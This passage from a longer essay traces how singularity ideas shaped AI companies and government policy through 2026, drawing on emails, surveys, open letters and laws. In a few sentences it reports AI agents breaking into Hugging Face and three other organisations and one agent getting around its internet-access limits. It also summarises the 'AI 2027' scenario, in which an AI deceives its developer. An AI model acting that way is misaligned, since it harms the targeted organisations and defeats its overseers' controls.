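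Some of what Kurzweil and Moravec promise can't be tested this way. They hold that a person is a pattern of information, so a perfect copy would be as good as the original. But a machine could copy a woman while she was still alive, and the copy's survival would give her little reason to accept her own death. No experiment could settle whether the copy was her, because it would sincerely remember having been her either way. Early Christians faced a similar problem when they asked how God could resurrect the same person after the body had rotted away.

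## Influence on AI laboratories and researchers

Many people who run AI laboratories talk about superintelligence in terms that go back to Good, Vinge or Kurzweil, but talk alone is weak evidence of influence. Boucher and McAvan (2026) describe a similar case in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all praised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which kindly superintelligent machines look after a society without money. Musk named his family office after one of the novels. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, so his admirers can't have adopted all his views. Boucher and McAvan think the novels give these men a ready-made picture of the future and a way to justify the upheaval on the way there, but they warn against treating the books as the cause of what the men do.

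A good case that the singularity story influenced someone should pass three tests:

- The person cites the story, preferably in a document written at the time.
- The person's conduct changed after meeting it.
- Profit or rivalry alone would not explain the conduct.

Profit and rivalry are the hardest explanations to rule out, partly because the idea of the singularity can create the rivalry. A company has much more to fear from a competitor if it expects the first superintelligence to decide everything than if it expects a better search engine.

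### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about AI in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. On his blog in 2011, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as his average estimate. He continued to develop AI after telling LessWrong that same year that it was the greatest risk of the century.

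Hassabis had wanted to build AI long before he met any singularitarians. He was designing computer games at seventeen, and later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain does what he wanted machines to do. In August 2010 he and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, where they met Peter Thiel, who helped pay for the event. Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first large investor. Profit is a poor explanation for the founders' choice to pursue general AI, since the company had no product and few investors then took the idea seriously. Profit explains much more after 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million.

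The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, came from social policy and now leads Microsoft's work on its own AI models and superintelligence. Fisher and Severini observe that in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he distances himself from singularitarians but repeats their main claims, that technology grows exponentially and will be almost impossible to control. Suleyman also points to demand, costs and inventors' incentives, so he may have reached these views independently of Vinge.

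### Kurzweil at Google

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012. Larry Page, the company's co-founder, recruited him personally, and Kurzweil summarised the job as bringing natural language understanding to Google. The hire is limited evidence that ideas about the singularity influenced the company, because Google had other reasons to want this work. Page had said in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google, and a search company makes more money if its computers understand what people ask.

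Kurzweil's group at Google worked on practical features such as suggested replies in Gmail. Other Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Google was clearly comfortable employing the world's best-known singularitarian, but nobody has shown that it would have acted very differently without him.

### OpenAI's founding emails

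There is better evidence about the founders of OpenAI, because their emails became public when Musk later sued the company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Altman was using Vinge's argument from competition as a reason to enter the race.

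Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both been reading about superintelligence before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and named Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, but his claim is consistent with the timing of these events.

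Rivalry with Google was clearly a motive for founding OpenAI. But Altman invested in startups and Musk made cars and rockets, so neither stood to lose much business if Google's AI improved. They feared what Google's owners might do with a superintelligence, or what the machine itself might do. Profit doesn't explain the founding well either. OpenAI was a non-profit, and one of its first researchers, Wojciech Zaremba, told *Wired* that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value to join.

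The idea of an intelligence explosion also affected how open OpenAI planned to be. In January 2016 Musk and his colleagues discussed by email a blog post about a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt intelligence explosion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that publishing everything could help somebody unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI first. He concluded that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as the technology got closer. OpenAI later stopped sharing much of it. When it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both safety and the competitive landscape. By then it had a for-profit arm and billions of dollars from Microsoft. The emails show that OpenAI had a safety reason for secrecy before it had anything to sell, but not whether safety or competition mattered more in 2023.

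### Altman's essays

Altman makes the same forecast in his essays, in steadily more cheerful terms. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), he described a loop in which smart machines help people make smarter ones. He imagined housing, food and education halving in price every two years for decades, and called the coming changes unstoppable. Fisher and Severini use this essay as an example of undiluted singularity thinking. In it, Altman also proposed that large companies and landowners pay 2.5% of the value of their shares and land each year into a fund for all American adults. He thought the fund could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

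In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. By describing life beyond the event horizon, he abandoned Vinge's idea that the future past that point can't be predicted.

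The change in tone suits Altman's interests. In 2015, when he called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity, he had no AI company. By 2025 he had one that needed hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, and predicting a gentle singularity appeals to investors more than predicting a lethal one. But he said that superhuman machines were coming before he stood to gain from it, which is a good reason to think he believes it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who voted to dismiss him in 2023, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often regard AGI as science fiction or marketing, but that the scientists and engineers building it treat it as "an entirely serious goal."

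He has also spent money in ways that profit doesn't explain. In 2016, he started planning a trial of basic income at Y Combinator because he expected technology to eliminate many jobs. The trial eventually paid 1,000 poorer Americans $1,000 a month for three years. This is evidence that he believed automation would eliminate jobs, though people can believe that without expecting a singularity.

### Self-improvement as a research goal

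Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design better machines. AI companies now set dates for building machines that can do this. OpenAI first announced a version of this goal as a safety measure. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a team that would build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on keeping superintelligence under control. The team broke up within a year, after its two leaders resigned. In October 2025 Altman announced a broader goal, which he said the company might totally fail to meet: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

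In September 2026, OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration" that it had reached the first target by its own measurements. It had defined the target modestly, as a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, treated an AI that could develop its own successor as a serious prospect, but did not set a deadline as OpenAI had. Cunningham and colleagues cite a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its successor on its own by the end of 2028.

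The companies say openly that they are working towards recursive self-improvement, but most of what they do would make sense even without I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Chip designers have used computers to design computers for half a century because it saves labour. AI researchers are among the most expensive employees in the world, with Meta reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million in 2025. An AI that could do their work would be worth building even if it never led to an intelligence explosion.

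The idea of an intelligence explosion suggests that a small lead may become permanent. Anthropic used this argument to raise money in 2023. According to TechCrunch, it told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far this hasn't happened, and Anthropic and OpenAI still overtake each other every few months. Maréchal points out that believers present rapid development both as a moral imperative and as the investment opportunity of a lifetime. When both motives would lead to the same action, observers can't tell from a company's conduct whether it is acting from conviction or for profit.

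### What researchers think about the pace

AI researchers who don't run companies are much more divided in their opinions. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the fourth in a series of surveys that began in 2016. Researchers estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and when machines could do every job. The table shows when researchers, taken together, expected the chance of each to reach 50%.

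| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two questions mean nearly the same thing, since a job is made up of tasks, yet the answers in the latest survey are 56 years apart. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know why. They found another large effect of wording in 2023. Researchers who were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave answers that averaged 17 years away, while the average was 34 years for those who were asked for the chance by years that the survey chose. The trend towards earlier dates is therefore more informative than any single date.

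AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. It asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The split was similar a year earlier, but the share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%. In 2023, 15.6% wanted "much faster" progress, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*.

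Wanting faster AI progress does not make a researcher an accelerationist. In the latest survey, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety, so some of those who wanted faster progress must have wanted that too. The median researcher also gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People often reduce this result to extinction alone. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, described it as about a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all", but the question also covered futures in which people survive without power.

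These answers predate the alarming events of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article in Romanian, reports a newer poll of 103 people, which the website Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly, and 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively. The poll is too small to show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

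Researchers seem to express the most worry about AI self-improvement in long interviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for themselves, so progress might speed up out of public view.

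Even researchers who accept the forecast don't always act on it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) includes an academic's account of a meeting mainly about self-improvement, held by the safety organisation FAR.AI. One participant looked as if he had just learned that he had a year to live. Some other researchers say, when asked, that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but they live as they did before. Academics were much warier of such talk at a similar meeting in 2017, because earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much.

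### Whether the surveys repeat the singularity story

Fisher and Severini's warning that expert surveys may echo singularity thinking referred to the poll that Müller and Bostrom reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The choice of respondents seems to have affected the results, though not enormously. The median year given for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040 among people from a conference on general AI and 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers.

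AI Impacts avoided the worst of this problem by writing to everyone it could find who had published at the chosen venues. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that the survey paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10% were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the journal version of the paper that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates.

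Grace's check makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the result, but it also raises doubt about what the number means, because someone who can't remember thinking about a question has probably not worked out the answer and may be repeating what colleagues or newspapers say. Better sampling can't remove this problem, which is close to Fisher and Severini's deeper worry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

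Two other results suggest that researchers were not simply repeating singularitarian ideas. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely, although the same group expected machines to surpass people eventually. Singularity thinking should also have made researchers' forecasts too early, but at least one looks much too late. In 2023 researchers expected to wait 22 years for an AI that could prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals. By the summer of 2026 Shantanu Jain of OpenAI was writing of AI "making frontier math breakthroughs", according to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*. He works for a company that sells such systems, but the forecast would be badly wrong even if he exaggerated.

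### The same story as a reason to slow down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies used Good's idea in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

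Shivam reports in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Like Altman in 2015, Gao thought that no company would stop by itself, but he concluded that the companies must agree to slow down, whereas Altman had concluded that he should join the race.

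The letter is good evidence that employees take the story seriously, though they gave up little by signing it. Leading companies might even gain from an agreement that slowed everyone down and preserved their lead. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic had already asked in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

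Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match the commitment. Altman had already told his staff that he was open to slowing OpenAI's development, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

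The companies also stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, and by the end of the month it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

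These pauses required more sacrifice than signatures did, but they are weaker evidence for the influence of singularity thinking. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and in September another agent got around the limits on its internet access. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. A firm whose product attacks other firms has ordinary reasons to stop and repair it, including lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, whatever it believes about a singularity. Still, people who expect machines to escape human control will probably see such an incident as more than a software fault, and may take longer to resume.

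The alarm grew in November. On the 5th, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, published the results of an eleven-week study by four of its researchers inside Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports their conclusion that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying it would help competitors, so outsiders can't check the finding. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much.

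Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, concluded that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about such disasters still expect them to be years away. The magazine also notes that their community is small. Christiano, for instance, is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has given similar warnings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same warnings from people who had never met.

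### Those who would not slow down

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that AI companies had no need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. If companies can each be trusted to do this, they have less need for an agreement. But a company can delay one product for a few weeks much more easily than it can accept falling a year behind its rivals, and the signatories were worried about the longer delay. Zuckerberg doesn't reject the forecast. He wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves.

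Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will come between people and all the information they receive. If he is right, a system for controlling the pace of frontier AI development could increase that danger by giving a few companies and governments more control over who may build AI. People who fear an intelligence explosion can share this worry. Most of the 25 researchers interviewed about automated research did, predicting that companies would keep their best systems to themselves.

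Not everyone at Meta shares Zuckerberg's view. Shengjia Zhao, the company's chief AI scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and wrote that AI was advancing at a rate society might not be ready for.

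## Influence on governments

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" addressed their request to the American government, which had been promising for a year and a half to speed up AI development. Governments record their reasons in laws, speeches and strategy papers, so they leave more evidence to examine than companies do. But a policy usually has many authors, who may want it for different reasons, and an official who privately expects a singularity may think it wiser to justify the policy publicly in terms of jobs.

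### Sociotechnical imaginaries

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared public vision of a future that technology will bring, which guides what institutions do. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw it as a danger that a responsible state had to contain, while South Korean officials saw it as a means of national development.

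*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses Jasanoff's later definition of an imaginary as a vision that people hold collectively, institutions have made stable, and somebody performs in public. One investor's manifesto doesn't meet these conditions, but it could become part of an imaginary if ministers repeated its claims and agencies built their plans on them.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) stresses that such visions are about how people ought to live, so they lend authority to whoever promises to deliver them. Its example is Sam Altman's claim that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now, which it treats as a moral warrant rather than a prediction. The claim can be both, and calling it a warrant doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

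### Three studies and their limits

Finding a vision in a government document is much easier than showing that it changed a decision. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read fourteen strategy documents that China, the United States, France and Germany issued between 2017 and 2021. The four governments told almost the same story, in which AI was coming whatever anyone did and the country had to adopt it to keep up with its rivals. They also described the future as uncertain, so the nation needed leaders to shape it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for leadership is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is inevitable. Effective accelerationists have the same difficulty.

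The four governments wanted different things from AI. German officials wrote about manufacturing and ethics, and French officials about medicine and clean transport. The Trump administration promised to empower the American worker, and the Chinese government wanted to forecast unrest and maintain "social stability".

Bareis and Katzenbach expect these promises to become hard to reverse, which they call lock-in. Once a government has spent money on a vision, companies depend on the funding and politicians on the vision's success. This happened with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which Britain and France agreed to build in 1962 under a treaty with no exit clause. Costs rose many times over, but both governments kept going, and only 14 of the aircraft ever carried paying passengers. Lock-in can also fail, as it did in 1993 when the US Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator in Texas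 after spending about $2 billion on it. Bareis and Katzenbach also expect resistance and setbacks. Lock-in is more a forecast than a finding, because they interpreted texts and did not trace the spending or interview officials.

Their study also suggests that governments can come to regard AI as inevitable without Vinge's influence. The story they describe is based on competition and historical change, and doesn't depend on a machine surpassing people. They mention general AI only in passing, as a myth that is always about to come true.

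Oldenburg and Papyshev looked at singularity ideas more directly, but at only one text for each of three camps. They used a text from Yudkowsky's institute for those who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and a statement of research philosophy from Timnit Gebru's institute for critics of AI's present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the group's own remedy. This stretches the idea of determinism too far, because a group that proposes a remedy believes people can still change the outcome.

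Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for similar assumptions in the policies of five governments and the European Union. They read Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025, which revoked earlier AI policies to "retain global leadership", as a turn towards accelerationism. But they say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved. They also find talk of AI as a strategic necessity in Russia and China, whose governments didn't need Andreessen's arguments to reach that view. Rivalry between states could therefore explain the resemblance between government policies and accelerationist ideas just as well as Andreessen's influence could.

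Onur Bakiner's 2023 article "Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law" has the most data of the three. He analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, companies, campaigners and other groups disagreed with one another and with lawmakers about what AI is and how far law can or should direct technology. No single vision prevailed. But the respondents were self-selected, and organisations with paid policy staff find it easier to respond. The responses also show only what each group wanted, so a researcher would have to trace particular demands into the final law to demonstrate influence.

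### Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest link between Good's paragraph and an official document is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI. In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay. One chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens by quoting Good's description of the intelligence explosion. Like many quotations of the passage, it ends just before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Aschenbrenner discusses control elsewhere, as an unsolved but solvable problem.

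Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient in a year or less. In his summary, *Situational Awareness*, on the website For Our Posterity, he wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He predicted that the American government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no startup could handle superintelligence. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) also listed his warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

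The argument depends on how much research speeds up. If ten years of progress are compressed into one, a country six months ahead may gain the equivalent of five years. If progress only doubles its pace, the same lead is worth one year, which matters but isn't decisive. A lead is also decisive only if the rival can't steal the model, copy it or sabotage the data centre, and Aschenbrenner himself thought theft was likely.

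In a sceptical reply, Lawfare, a national security law publication, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. By the summer of 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. He therefore has a reason to want others to believe him, although he will also lose money if he is wrong.

In September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended the essay to her Twitter followers. Two months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority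 rating for their supplies.

The timing and the analogy suggest but do not prove that Aschenbrenner had some influence. Altman had used the same analogy in 2015, and Congress created the commission in 2000 to watch China, so it was always likely to describe AI as a contest with China. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries which first exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. His argument is based on history and would apply equally to earlier technologies such as the steam engine. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, and he later became an under secretary of state.

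Congress did not take up the recommendation. In November 2025, Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a project "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It gives scientists in government laboratories AI tools and data for their research, but does not aim to build AGI.

### Speeding up without a singularity

Most official American texts of 2025 argued for speed without mentioning a singularity, and some officials argued against the idea. At a summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also promised that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them, which Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Land would all have disputed.

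Vance did use one of Andreessen's arguments, that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen accusing chief executives in 2023 of hoping that regulation would create a cartel protected from startups. Vance had been a venture capitalist, so he may well have heard the argument from colleagues. But many people who have never heard of e/acc agree with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often capture their regulators.

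David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the best models were close in ability and none had pulled ahead by improving itself. Rejecting the singularity helped his case for fewer rules more than believing in it would have, since an ordinary technology doesn't need special regulation.

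The administration had published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", two weeks earlier. The plan contains more than 90 actions, including removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American AI to allies. It compares the contest with China to the space race and promises a golden age for American workers, but does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. It also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, though Andreessen's manifesto gives no reason for either.

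The administration's allies also tried to override state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Supporters said companies couldn't compete with China while obeying fifty sets of rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican governors opposed it, as did Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, who wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians. In December Trump signed an order that created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the companies still needed Congress to override them.

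| Text | Singularity ideas | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", June 2024 | AGI, intelligence explosion, superintelligence | China, military advantage |
| Commission's report, November 2024 | AGI | China |
| Order on "barriers", January 2025 | None | American leadership, security, prosperity |
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | None, and he denied that AI would replace workers | Jobs, industry, foreign rivals |
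| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | China, jobs, exports |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | None | China, the cost of fifty sets of rules |

People with strong views about AI's future have funded political campaigns. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors, including Joe Lonsdale, launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour a single, light set of national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on advanced AI and was running for Congress. Early advertisements attacked him over work that his former employer, Palantir, had done for immigration enforcement, which suggests that the donors didn't expect the case for faster AI to sway voters.

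These donors would spend on the same candidates whether they were motivated by belief in acceleration or by commercial interest. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in many AI companies, whose value would fall if regulation made their products more expensive. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner, took charge of the federal civil service. These appointments could have brought both Andreessen's ideas and his firm's interests into the White House. The AI company Anthropic funded the other side in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules.

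### Warnings that reached governments

Governments have also taken up the forecast of superhuman machines as a reason for caution. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, said the alarm bells over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and the world had to take them seriously. He supported the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

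Fisher and Severini object that Guterres presented the statement as the judgment of experts in general, although experts disagree about whether AGI would be dangerous and whether it will transform society at all. This is a fair criticism of what he said about extinction. But he was speaking at the launch of a paper on false information and hatred online, and he added that the new technology must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing.

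In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that has escaped control. Reed's account may be the most direct evidence that a story about runaway AI affected a president. Reed said Biden also had other reasons for concern, having seen fake pictures of himself and heard cloned voices.

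The most widely read warning since then is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an imaginary American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company ends up with an AI that deceives it. In one ending, leaders decide to slow down and people survive; in the other, they race on and the AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Critics attacked the dates and the modelling behind them. Later that year Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave about 2030 as his estimate, but he returned to 2027 after events in 2026.

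Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States would pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In July the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

A senior official had read a detailed account of an intelligence explosion, but his government's policy didn't visibly change. By the tests applied to the laboratories, that is weak evidence of influence. The scenario may even have supplied an argument for the policy it warned against, since in it China steals American models and is only months behind. Similarly, in 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and he responded by starting the research that led to an American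 one.

Some members of Congress drew the opposite conclusion. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The tests would check for signs that a system might escape human control. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence.

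### Laws that accelerationists didn't want

Several recent laws would not have passed if accelerationists controlled policy. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a similar law that Bores had sponsored, in the same month that Trump signed his order against state laws. The act takes effect in January 2027.

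Illinois legislators acted on worries more immediate than superintelligence. In August 2025 the state banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy, and since January 2026 it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

These victories over the industry were partial. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that Andreessen's firm and OpenAI had opposed. The 2025 law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and its strictest requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For those companies, a single fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

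The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. One of the AI Act's introductory paragraphs echoes the idea of an intelligence explosion, listing among the dangers of the most capable models that they might copy themselves or train other models. But most of the Act deals with more familiar dangers, such as AI that unfairly rejects people for jobs or loans.

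In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue that the EU is less independent of the industry than these powers suggest. They compared the AI Act with ethics guidelines from 2019 and the voluntary code of practice the EU issued in 2025 to help developers comply. They think the code makes large technology companies partners in regulating themselves. They attribute this to the companies' expertise, Europe's dependence on their infrastructure, and lobbying. Technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry does. But Meta refused to sign the code, so the code can't have given the companies everything they wanted.

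Oleart and Flores Moleón also note that the Commission's 2025 plan for AI refers to a race in which Europe risks falling behind the United States and China. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. Companies and several governments had asked for more time, citing cost and competitiveness.

### Superintelligence becomes an official word

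In September 2026 the American government adopted the vocabulary that it had avoided a year earlier, though Trump still opposed slowing AI. He first rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on the 26th he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

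According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton used to run the agency that regulates American financial markets, and the Accord's terms resemble the legal requirements for company accounts introduced after the Enron fraud. The reported terms could make a company more careful, but they don't address how fast AI should improve.

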